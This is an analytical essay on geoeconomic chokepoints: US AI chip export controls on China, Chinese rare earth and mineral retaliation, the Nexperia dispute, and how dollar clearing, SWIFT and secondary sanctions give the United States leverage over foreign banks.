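Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, produces many of them. Neither company publishes how many it makes. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. If both figures are right and Huawei kept to its plan, its output has grown quickly but is still smaller than the number of H200s Washington was prepared to let China buy.

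SMIC still loses many chips to defects because it lacks ASML's most advanced machines, and American rules restrict the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs. In September 2026 Huawei brought the launch of its next AI chip forward by nine months, to early 2027, according to an AFP report in Head Topics. The earlier launch shows progress in design, but the number of customers who can get the chip will depend on how many of the chips work and on the supply of memory.

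Investors expect the Chinese industry to grow. Shares in the chip designer Moore Threads rose about 500% on their first day of trading in December 2025, and the company raised $1.13 billion. Shares in Cambricon, another designer, had risen 144% in a year. Both share prices depend partly on the controls, because the companies would face much more competition if NVIDIA could sell freely and Beijing let customers buy.

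Software also holds back Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software developers need to use them as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that, for at least a few years, Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind late in 2026. These gaps are between released models. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between what the laboratories can do may be larger.

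When AI improves faster, a seven-month lag represents a larger gap in ability. A country can therefore stay the same number of months behind while its models fall further behind in what they can do.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the gap harder still to interpret. It lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less computing power, because the developer need not repeat all the experiments behind the stronger model. The US government has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models, according to the AFP report on chips. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

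If the official is right, the small gap does not show that chips matter little, because Chinese companies may have made up for a shortage of chips by learning from models that others trained with plenty. Chip restrictions do not directly stop this distillation, since a customer can collect a model's answers through an ordinary account. Distillation is probably better for catching up than for overtaking, because it needs a stronger model to copy. As long as American companies fail to stop it, distillation could therefore keep Chinese developers only a few months behind, whatever happens to their chip supply.

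### What Chinese laboratories say limits them

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In a December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to having less computing power than the leading American laboratories. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all access to NVIDIA chips abroad.

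Chinese developers have reasons to exaggerate how much the chip restrictions hurt them. They can use the restrictions to excuse a weaker model, and complaining may persuade Beijing to let them import more chips. But they also have reasons to play down the harm, since Beijing wants them to show that Chinese chips are good enough. The Information reported that DeepSeek had trained a new model on thousands of smuggled chips, and DeepSeek did not respond to AFP's request for comment.

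By 2025, only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión. Poe Zhao, who runs the publication Hello China Tech, told AFP that NVIDIA chips are no longer the only way to do top-level work but still make it faster and easier. Training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and more engineers. So the shortage of NVIDIA chips seems mostly to raise Chinese developers' costs, which the richest of them can afford.

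### What companies did when the controls hit them

*Geoeconomic Pressure* (2025), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger with Antonio Coppola, looks at how firms in general respond to economic pressure. The four economists used language models to read company earnings calls and analysts' reports going back to 2008. When a firm discussed tariffs, sanctions or export controls, the models recorded what it had done about them. The 2025 draft covered roughly 785,000 documents, and the latest version covers about 1.2 million, according to Pflueger's comments on the study (*Discussion*, 2026).

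Firms affected by tariffs mostly reported price changes. Nearly half of those in the country imposing a tariff reported paying more for inputs, and nearly a quarter reported charging customers more. Firms affected by export controls were more likely to report doing more research and investing more at home, and almost all of that increase came from firms in the targeted countries. In the results Pflueger presents, Chinese firms targeted by export controls were about 37 percentage points more likely to report extra research than affected firms that were neither Chinese nor in a targeted country.

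The difference makes sense because a firm facing a tariff can keep buying the input and pass on some of the added cost, while a firm cut off by an export control has to find another supplier or learn to make the input itself. SMIC told investors in early 2022, after an earlier round of American sanctions, that it had quickly begun to build new factories. Rigol, a Chinese maker of electronic measuring instruments, told investors in 2023 that foreign technology restrictions meant it had to do more research and expand production.

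The study also tested whether the United States targets chokepoints. The economists calculated how much China would lose if it could no longer buy each type of American product. Firms making the products whose loss would hurt China most were nearly three times as likely as firms making a typical product to report American export controls or sanctions on China. The trade data are rough, but the pattern suggests that officials look for products that are hard to replace.

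This is good evidence that export controls prompt firms to look for substitutes, but weaker evidence about whether they find them. The language model recorded a response only if the firm attributed it to the controls. Iacoviello (2026) points out in *Discussion of “Geoeconomic Pressure”* that a yes-or-no answer about investment doesn't show how much a firm invested. Chinese executives may also want to publicize research that fits Beijing's policy, though the economists found similar patterns in reports by outside analysts. Export controls also mostly affect technology firms, which do a lot of research anyway, while tariffs affect all kinds of firms.

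### Did the controls buy time or build a rival?

Many members of Congress from both parties think the controls bought time. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, credits America's lead in AI largely to its dominance in computing power. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress calculated that if the United States had banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026, and nobody had smuggled any, it would have gained 31 times as much AI computing power as China. A perfectly enforced ban has never existed. But smuggling is itself evidence that the controls bought time, because people would not pay black market prices for NVIDIA chips if Chinese ones did the same job.

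Some American technology leaders also want to block sales. Concern for national security may well motivate them, but a ban would also benefit American AI developers commercially, because it weakens their Chinese competitors and may leave them more chips from the suppliers they share.

Huang argues that the controls are creating NVIDIA's future competitors. He said in October 2025 that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to nothing, and he thinks Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology if they could buy it. Some members of the Trump administration agree. NVIDIA has a financial interest in this argument, since Huang has described China as a $50 billion market, and so does AMD, which makes a similar one. That doesn't make them wrong, and the earnings calls support the first half of Huang's argument, that the controls made Chinese firms work harder on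 substitutes.

The second half of the argument looks weaker after the events of 2026. Washington offered the H200, and Beijing restricted purchases to protect its own chipmakers. If China's government will not allow dependence on American chips, selling more of them cannot create it. Huang could answer that the controls led Beijing to avoid dependence and that the offer came too late. But by 2015 China had already adopted a plan to make more of its own chips, and the United States had cut off Huawei in 2019 and 2020. The 2022 controls may have sped up an existing policy.

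Beijing has to balance the interests of Chinese chipmakers against those of Chinese chip buyers. Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon gain from any barrier to NVIDIA, whether Washington or Beijing imposes it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent want the best chips they can get, which is probably why they got exceptions.

A chip ban can slow Chinese AI developers for several years while also giving Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had. Restrictions on chipmaking machines partly offset this side effect by limiting how quickly Huawei can serve those customers. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on when a lead in AI matters most. Someone who expects the next few years to be decisive will accept a stronger Huawei in 2035, while someone who expects a competition lasting decades may prefer to keep China buying from NVIDIA, if that is still possible.

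No one can observe what China would have done without the controls. They began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Spending on AI and AI chips then surged worldwide, and Chinese chipmakers would surely have grown in any case. The gap between American and Chinese models does not settle much either, because critics can cite a gap of only a few months as proof that the controls failed, and supporters can reply that it would have closed completely without them. The United States also never enforced one set of rules for long. It allowed redesigned chips, banned them, and later allowed better ones, while smugglers brought hundreds of thousands more into China. Supporters can blame poor results on this inconsistency, while critics think any controls on such a valuable product would leak.

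The rule on data centres abroad may produce somewhat better evidence, because it changes one source of chips on a known date. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until about mid-February 2027 to get licences. If Moonshot's reported forecast is right, its releases should then become noticeably less frequent. But American companies are also trying to stop distillation, and Huawei's new chip is due in the same quarter, so even a clear change in the pace of Chinese model releases will have more than one possible cause.

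## Retaliation with other chokepoints

China responded to the American chip controls by withholding minerals, because American factories depend on Chinese refineries. Hardly anyone outside China depends on Chinese AI chips, so withholding those would have had little effect.

The risk of such retaliation makes a restriction less valuable to the controller. Suppose a restriction is worth $10 billion to the controller, and retaliation would cost it $15 billion. The restriction is then worth imposing only if the chance of retaliation is below two in three. That chance depends partly on what retaliating costs the target, and withholding rare earths costs China little. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and their magnets in 2024, according to *How to Fight an Economic War* by Fishman (2026), a scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations. Fishman compares this with an estimate by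 US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of America's supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion.

That estimate looks high. Bogmans and colleagues simulated a much larger cut in rare earth supplies and found a smaller loss, even when firms had almost no ability to use substitutes. When they assumed easier substitution, the average loss was equivalent to less than $2 billion for an economy the size of the United States. So China would lose far less than its customers while they have no substitutes, but perhaps at least as much as they would once they have them.

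### From one banned customer to a worldwide rule

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced new controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which banned, "in principle", exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. The notice also tightened checks on graphite exports and prohibited selling the US military any dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. It threatened legal action against anyone in any country who passed such Chinese goods on to Americans.

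The next measure did more damage, although it required licences rather than banning exports. In April 2025, days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) required a licence to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and the magnets that contain them. The rule applied to every destination, so American buyers could not simply get Chinese magnets through a supplier in another country.

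Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers cut production or closed plants, according to IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Ford temporarily shut a factory that makes its Explorer. Fishman credits the shortages with bringing the Trump administration quickly to the negotiating table. The administration agreed to lower its tariffs. China then granted licences and exports recovered, but the licensing requirement stayed.

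On 29 September 2025 BIS, the US export control agency, announced its Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the Entity List's licence requirement to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed companies, counting their combined stakes, so 30% held by one and 20% by another was enough, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains.

Ten days later China issued six notices. Five covered additional rare earths, processing equipment and know-how, battery materials and superhard materials. The sixth, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, parts containing them, or the metal targets that chip factories use to coat wafers, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. A $500 motor part with 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in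 its magnets would have met that threshold.

In principle, MOFCOM would have refused licences to foreign military users. It would have decided case by case on applications connected with logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, advanced memory, and AI research with potential military uses. Each seller would have had to give the next buyer a signed declaration of the Chinese content, which would have spread enforcement along the supply chain. Beijing would have learned from the licence applications who was making what.

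### What the truce suspended

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its six October notices. China also paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

These pauses were due to expire in November 2026, but both governments extended them by two months. The October notices are on hold until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The American broadcaster VOA reports that the pause on the gallium ban lasts until 27 January. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule on hold until 10 January.

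The truce never covered several of the Chinese controls, as the law firm Pillsbury noted when it began.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military (December 2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, and stricter graphite checks (December 2024) | Suspended to 27 January 2027, but exporters still need ordinary licences |
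| Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products (2025) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, all destinations (April 2025) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations (April 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027, but exporters must apply for licences |
| Six notices, including the rule on goods made abroad (October 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
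| US Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

Neither government has repealed its measures. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS can reinstate the Affiliates Rule without further notice.

The April licences may matter most day to day, because Beijing can use them to apply pressure without announcing it, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a late licence is a threat or slow paperwork. American officials have complained that Chinese magnets are arriving more slowly and in smaller quantities than expected. A former senior US official told The National that some in the government believe China has "overpromised and underdelivered".

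### Why refineries are harder to replace than mines

According to the IEA, in 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the strongest type of magnet. Its share grows at each stage because the later stages are harder to copy. Separating the metals is especially difficult because they are chemically similar. Chinese refineries operate at large scale, with cheap energy, experienced workers and nearby magnet makers to buy their output.

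A new refinery elsewhere has none of these advantages. Few companies outside China make the equipment, so it costs more and can take years to arrive. The ore also yields cerium and lanthanum, which are plentiful and hard to sell at a good price, and it often contains radioactive thorium and uranium. Customers usually want to see a plant working before they sign a long contract, so its owners have to spend heavily before they have any certain income.

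A new mine therefore does little for a buyer if the ore still has to go to China. If every project announced outside China goes ahead, refineries outside China will be able to process only about two-thirds of the expected mine output by 2035, and magnet factories about a third. Existing magnet plants, even with planned expansions, would meet under a fifth of magnet demand outside China that year.

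New American projects and higher production in Malaysia helped reduce China's share of refining from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and it could fall to 70% by 2035, according to IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The other suppliers' combined share would then be at least triple its 2023 level, which should remove much of China's power over buyers who can also get their magnets made elsewhere.

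Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have everything it needs in 10 months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested it will take two years. Fishman estimates that a rare earth mine usually takes nine years to open.

Stockpiles would work sooner. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could maintain a year's worth of their exposed imports for a net operating cost of about $200 million. But most of that stock would have to come from China, under Chinese licences. Buyers can also use less of the rare earths, as Japan did after China restricted its supplies in 2010. Japanese demand for them is now 30% lower.

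### Nexperia

Retaliation can also happen at a point that nobody had thought of as a chokepoint. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the company, saying it wanted to stop Nexperia from moving operations to China. It accused Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, of a conflict of interest and of trying to dismiss three important non-Chinese board members, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*.

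Beijing had no say over the board of Nexperia, a Dutch company, but a plant in Dongguan, China, packaged the company's chips. When China banned their export, carmakers ran short, which threatened production in several countries. The Dutch government suspended its order that November, China lifted the ban, and the shortage eased, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

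Nexperia was a chokepoint for a few weeks, even though it had no monopoly on simple chips, because carmakers need time to approve a different chip and a car can't leave the factory without one. The Dutch government probably could not have foreseen this from concentration figures for the chip industry, since the risk depended on where one company finished its products.

Nexperia has not recovered. A Dutch court has taken control of the company away from Wingtech, and its Dutch and Chinese operations have split. Nexperia is now suing Wingtech and its founder for $2 billion, alleging that they built a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech denies this and wants $8 billion from the Dutch government. According to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a court in Amsterdam has ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of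 its Chinese lawsuits or face penalties of up to €300 million, but Wingtech says the order has no force in China. A Dongguan court has barred several parties from selling shares in Nexperia.

### The case that everyone ends up less safe

Farrell, Newman and the political scientist Yeling Tan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that governments now see the world economy as a set of chokepoints to seize or defend. According to Farrell's summary in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, a government counts the chokepoints it holds and the ones that others hold over it, and tries to improve the balance. It gives much less thought to what happens when its rivals do the same.

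When one country gains control of a chokepoint, others feel less secure and build chokepoints of their own, which leaves everyone more exposed. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, an idea they developed to explain arms races between states that mainly wanted to be safe. The three authors add that officials expect to hit a chosen target precisely but regularly hurt bystanders too, which brings more countries into the race.

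Farrell and Newman's evidence for how the race began comes from *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote. *Driven to Self-Reliance* analyses about half a million articles on science and technology from more than 650 Chinese newspapers, published between 2005 and 2021, along with policy documents and leaders' speeches. Chinese discussion moved from relying on foreign technology towards self-reliance for the sake of security after Edward Snowden's disclosure of American surveillance in 2013 and the American campaign against Chinese technology companies from 2018. The government reorganised its institutions in the same direction.

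Newspapers in China follow the official line, so they are a reasonable guide to when that line changed, but a weaker guide to why it changed, because a government can use a foreign threat to justify what it already wanted to do. The newspaper data also end before China's recent mineral controls.

The evidence that China copied American legal tools is stronger, because anyone can compare the texts. Pillsbury describes the October 2025 rule as China's first attempt to control goods made abroad under its export law. One part covers foreign goods with a small share of Chinese content, much as American rules cover foreign goods above a threshold of American content. Another covers goods made with Chinese technology, as the foreign direct product rule does for American technology. The rule also treats any company at least half owned by a listed company as listed itself, as the Affiliates Rule had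 done ten days earlier.

The United States and China have also accused each other of economic coercion. In 2025 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the Chinese rule "an exercise in economic coercion". In November 2026 China's foreign ministry called the American rule on data centres "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

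China's copying of American tools doesn't prove that it acted out of fear. It had already restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, though Farrell notes that it did so informally, through unexplained delays. It seems to have copied the legal framework for such restrictions from the United States. Medeiros and Polk (2025) argue that Beijing appears to use export controls not only to retaliate but also to keep other countries dependent on Chinese technology and to extend its legal reach abroad. If they are right, American restraint might have slowed China's build-up of these controls but would not have prevented it. The security dilemma would then explain only part of the build-up, which fear may well have started and ambition sustained.

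### The case for disciplined use

Fishman agrees that every use of a chokepoint pushes other countries to protect themselves, but thinks the United States can keep its power by using it more carefully. He argues it should act only at true chokepoints, and only where a cut-off would hurt the target much more than the United States. American tariffs usually fail this test because the United States takes only about 13% of the world's imports, so even a country it shut out completely could sell to almost 90% of the world market.

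Washington should also decide in advance whether it wants to deter China from invading Taiwan or weaken China before an invasion. For deterrence, it would do best to sell China plenty of chips and threaten to cut off the supply if China invades, whereas to weaken China it should cut off the chips now. Fishman thinks the Trump administration has wavered between these aims.

When Washington does act, he wants it to act forcefully from the start, because gradual tightening gives the target time to adapt. He also wants it to act with allies, so that customers who leave the dollar don't find an ally's currency safer. He thinks Congress should put some sectors off limits to sanctions unless it approves them, and make it harder for presidents to sanction allies. Such a law could provide the binding promise of restraint that, in Clayton and colleagues' model, keeps other countries from leaving.

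The record gives little reason to expect this discipline. Fishman himself reports that every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of the one before, although officials of both parties warned against overuse. The advice to strike suddenly and hard may also make the security dilemma worse, because a government known for doing so gives others more reason to prepare than one that moves in small steps.

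Fishman argues that the United States should deter Chinese retaliation. The economist Adam Posen argued in April 2025 that China could always escalate further than the United States, and that Washington should seek calmer relations until it depended less on Chinese goods. Fishman replies that the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines are much harder to replace than refined rare earths. In 2018, American export controls brought the Chinese telecoms company ZTE close to collapse within weeks, and it survived only because Xi asked Trump for a reprieve. Fishman thinks the United States has the means to retaliate and lacks only the willingness to accept the consequences.

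If both countries can do each other serious harm, both may hold back. Farrell, Newman and Tan see such a stalemate, but think that distrust makes it fragile and that one mistake could set off an escalation. This restraint may also fail because a chokepoint loses its force as the other side finds substitutes, which may tempt a government to use it early.

### Did the mineral threat change the chip controls?

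Fear of retaliation clearly changed one American policy. The United States has twice put the Affiliates Rule on hold in exchange for a pause in Chinese mineral controls. The rule would have affected many Chinese technology companies but was not specifically about AI chips.

The effect on the chip controls themselves is harder to establish. Fishman writes that after the October 2025 notices, Washington also began easing restrictions on NVIDIA's AI chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a "tacit understanding" that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. The timing is consistent with this, since Trump agreed to H200 sales only weeks after the Busan meeting. But NVIDIA had also lobbied for such sales, the government takes a share of the revenue, and some officials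 wanted China to depend on American chips. The mineral threat was probably one reason among several, though nobody outside the administration can say how much it mattered.

On 16 November 2026, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China still had its mineral controls, but the threat of them, which had seemed to restrain Washington, was no longer enough. The NVIDIA scandal had made leniency on chips look worse at home, and Washington may also have thought Xi unlikely to retaliate just before a summit.

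If so, it guessed right, at least at first. The next day, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the pause on the gallium ban expire as scheduled on 27 November, but it extended the pause instead. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027.

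Those weeks provide evidence for both sides of the argument. Neither government escalated as far as it could have, as one would expect if mutual vulnerability deters. But the United States added a major chip control despite the truce, and neither country feels safe enough to stop trying to depend less on the other. Governments' funding commitments for critical minerals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion, and Beijing still steers buyers towards Chinese chips. If these efforts succeed, each country will have less to fear from the other's retaliation and so less reason to hold back.

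## Payments and banking as points of control

The United States and its allies supply most of the world's international banking services, and American officials have long used those services to reach people and companies otherwise outside American jurisdiction. China does not control finance to the degree that it controls rare earths.

### One payment from Azerbaijan to Belarus

A bank that wants to pay dollars abroad usually needs an account at another bank that can move them, called a correspondent bank. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a fertiliser maker in Belarus that sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and wants dollars. The customer's bank has a dollar account at JPMorgan Chase, and the seller's bank has one at Citibank. The payment then takes four steps:

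1. The customer's bank instructs JPMorgan to pay.
2. JPMorgan takes the money out of the Azerbaijani bank's account.
3. JPMorgan pays Citibank, using the accounts that both hold at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve.
4. Citibank adds the money to the Belarusian bank's account, and that bank pays the fertiliser maker.

Neither company is American and the fertiliser never enters the United States, but the money passes through two American banks, JPMorgan and Citibank. If the US government has sanctioned the Belarusian bank, they have to stop the payment and in some cases freeze the money.

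Few banks can clear large dollar payments. Many of these payments go through CHIPS, a private clearing system that works out what its member banks owe one another. CHIPS had 42 participants in 2025 and handled about $2 trillion a day, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026).

American control depends on American banks, not on the dollar itself, as *OFAC guidance Dollar Transactions* points out. Two foreign banks can settle a dollar payment on the books of a third, and Hong Kong has its own system for settling dollar payments. But without the Federal Reserve backing the payment, the receiving bank has to trust that the bank in the middle won't fail.

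The Treasury can also penalise a foreign company for causing American banks to break sanctions. In 2017 Godfrey Phillips India, a tobacco company in Mumbai, sold tobacco that went to North Korea through China. Intermediaries in Hong Kong paid it about $369,000. They sent most of the payments to an Indian bank, but three American institutions cleared them along the way. The company settled for $332,500, according to OFAC (2023), the Treasury office that administers sanctions. British American Tobacco agreed to pay OFAC $508.6 million in another case involving North Korea and dollar payments.

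Between 2017 and early 2025, about one in five penalty cases brought by OFAC, the US sanctions office, relied at least partly on dollar payments cleared through the United States. These cases accounted for about 60% of the total penalty amount. Some legal scholars doubt that international law allows penalties on this basis, because clearing a payment is such a slight connection with the United States. In the first 16 months of President Trump's second term, OFAC brought no penalty case on this basis alone.

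### Messages and money

SWIFT only carries messages, though people often describe it as the system that moves the world's money. In the fertiliser example, it would carry the instruction to JPMorgan. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) explains that SWIFT holds no accounts and settles no payments. A bank cut off from SWIFT can still send instructions in other ways, though more slowly and with more mistakes, as long as it keeps its account at Citibank. If its correspondents drop it, access to SWIFT won't help, because they will no longer pay on its behalf.

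The United States has direct legal power over banks in New York, while SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that follows EU law. SWIFT refused a request from human rights groups to disconnect Myanmar's banks in 2004, but it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 after the EU ordered it to. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and the EU stayed in. SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks again after Washington threatened it with sanctions, although no European law required it to.

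SWIFT's messages also show who is paying whom. From October 2001 the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records from SWIFT's American data centre, and at first it received every message sent within a given period. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. After European protests, SWIFT set up a separate European zone whose traffic does not pass through the American centre.

The 2022 measures against Russia show that a bank's access to payment messages and its access to payments can be cut off separately. SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March, but not Sberbank, the country's largest. The US Treasury had already given American institutions 30 days to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts, in an order quoted in Alhambra Partners' *SWIFT Isn’t the Nuclear Option for Russia*. So for a few months, until SWIFT disconnected it in June, Sberbank could send SWIFT messages but could not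 make dollar payments through American banks.

Western governments also froze the reserves that the Russian central bank held in their countries. Friedlander, Nikoladze and colleagues judged at the time, in *Global Sanctions Dashboard* (2022), that the sanctions on the central bank mattered most and that the SWIFT ban would do less than most people expected.

### Why banks refuse lawful business

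Primary American sanctions apply to Americans and to business that passes through the United States, including payments that American banks clear. Secondary sanctions can penalize foreigners for business with no American connection. For example, a Chinese bank can handle a yuan payment for a Russian arms supplier without involving an American bank. Since December 2023, the Treasury has been able to punish the Chinese bank for this by closing its American correspondent accounts or freezing its assets in the United States.

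In June 2024, OFAC extended this threat to significant business with anyone the United States had sanctioned under its main Russia programme (OFAC, 2024). That November it added Gazprombank, Russia's main remaining bank for international payments, and more than 50 other financial institutions to its sanctions list. Bank of China and other Chinese banks then blocked payments from the sanctioned institutions, according to Euromaidan Press' *More Chinese banks cut ties with sanctioned Russian financial institutions* (2024). China's government had not joined the sanctions, but its banks complied because they needed dollars.

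Banks also refuse business that the sanctions allow, which is known as over-compliance. If a trading company brings a bank $20,000 a year in fees and checking its suppliers and customers properly would cost $30,000, the bank would lose money on the company even if the checks found nothing wrong. OFAC's 2024 guidance suggests sending questionnaires to customers who trade in sensitive goods and restricting those who don't reply, but closing a small customer's account is cheaper.

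The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about 22% between 2011 and 2019, although the value of cross-border payments grew. Sanctions are one reason, but the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* attributes much of the decline to the cost and uncertainty of anti-money-laundering rules. Small countries lose the most, because they bring banks little business to cover the cost of the checks.

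*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) provides the best evidence on sanctions, using data on which banks hold accounts with which others, known as correspondents. Among sanctioned banks that reported any correspondents, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% to 28%, and the share with a euro correspondent fell from 85% to 22%. These banks also lost yuan correspondents. Those that could still pay in dollars usually needed longer chains of banks.

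In Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar, where sanctions expanded most, unsanctioned banks also lost connections, even though they could have taken over their sanctioned rivals' customers. Matvos and Neiman think foreign banks were probably avoiding these countries altogether. Falling trade and departing companies may explain some of the loss, but it also fits a pattern described in earlier work. *Secondary effects of financial sanctions* (Newman and Zhang, 2024) finds that banks that fear American enforcement tend to withdraw even from third countries that might expose them to sanctioned business.

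When banks block more payments than sanctions law requires, they help the sanctioning government at their own expense. They also hurt people whom the government says it isn't targeting. American sanctions on Russia exempt food and medicine, but the exemption only allows banks to handle payments for these goods and doesn't require them to. Some researchers associate sanctions with higher death rates, and blocked payments for permitted goods are one possible reason.

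### Eighty or ninety per cent of foreign finance

Clayton and colleagues estimate from 2019 data that the United States and its allies, including the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, supplied more than 80% or 90% of the foreign financial services that many countries bought. The United States alone had a smaller share, so a country that lost only American services could have turned to London or Frankfurt.

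By the earlier formula for the cost of replacing a supplier, losing 85% of foreign finance raises the effective price of finance far more than losing 95% of foreign goods raises the effective price of goods. Finance therefore accounts for a large part of the American group's power, although countries spend far less on it than on goods. Nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing.

These figures are only a rough guide to payments because they measure trade in all financial services, including insurance, and a country could replace its foreign insurer more easily than its access to dollars. The estimate also assumes that the allies act together. In 2018 they disagreed about Iran, but SWIFT and many European companies followed Washington anyway because they could not afford to lose their American business. On payments, the United States may therefore be able to count on its allies'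 banks even without their governments' support.

### What Russia and China have built

After the first sanctions over Ukraine in 2014, lenders shifted their lending to Russia from dollars towards euros. The dollar's share of foreign banks' claims on the country fell from 65% to 25% by 2021, while the euro's rose from 20% to 45%, according to *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025). The euro gave little protection in 2022, when the EU joined the United States in imposing much harsher sanctions.

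Russia also built its own messaging system, SPFS, which had 573 participants in mid-2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. Most of its early members were from Russia or other former Soviet countries. In 2021 it carried only about a fifth of transfers within Russia. Since June 2024 the EU has barred its companies outside Russia from connecting to SPFS, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU imposes sanctions against Russian analogue of SWIFT* (2024). The US Treasury has warned foreign banks about dealing with SPFS members, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Sanctions Gazprombank, Continues to Target Russian Financial Sector*. So joining SPFS can put at risk the dollar business that a foreign bank would want an alternative to protect. In October 2026 President Putin urged African countries to use it. Russia has let foreign banks open branches there since September 2025, but none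 has done so.

China's system, CIPS, settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. In 2021 it handled about $12.7 trillion, roughly what CHIPS handled in seven working days, and most of its payments still used SWIFT messages. Chinese banks face the same risk as other foreign banks, and those with the most customers abroad need dollars most. The banks with the least to lose from serving sanctioned Russians are therefore probably small ones with little foreign business.

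The alternatives have still changed how some countries pay. In 2021, dollars or euros offered banks in Belarus the shortest route to over 80% of foreign banks, and yuan almost never did. By 2025, dollars and euros offered the shortest route in fewer than half of cases, and yuan in about a fifth. In countries without heavy sanctions, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point. In most of the developing and emerging economies covered by Matvos and Neiman's data, the dollar's share has barely fallen.

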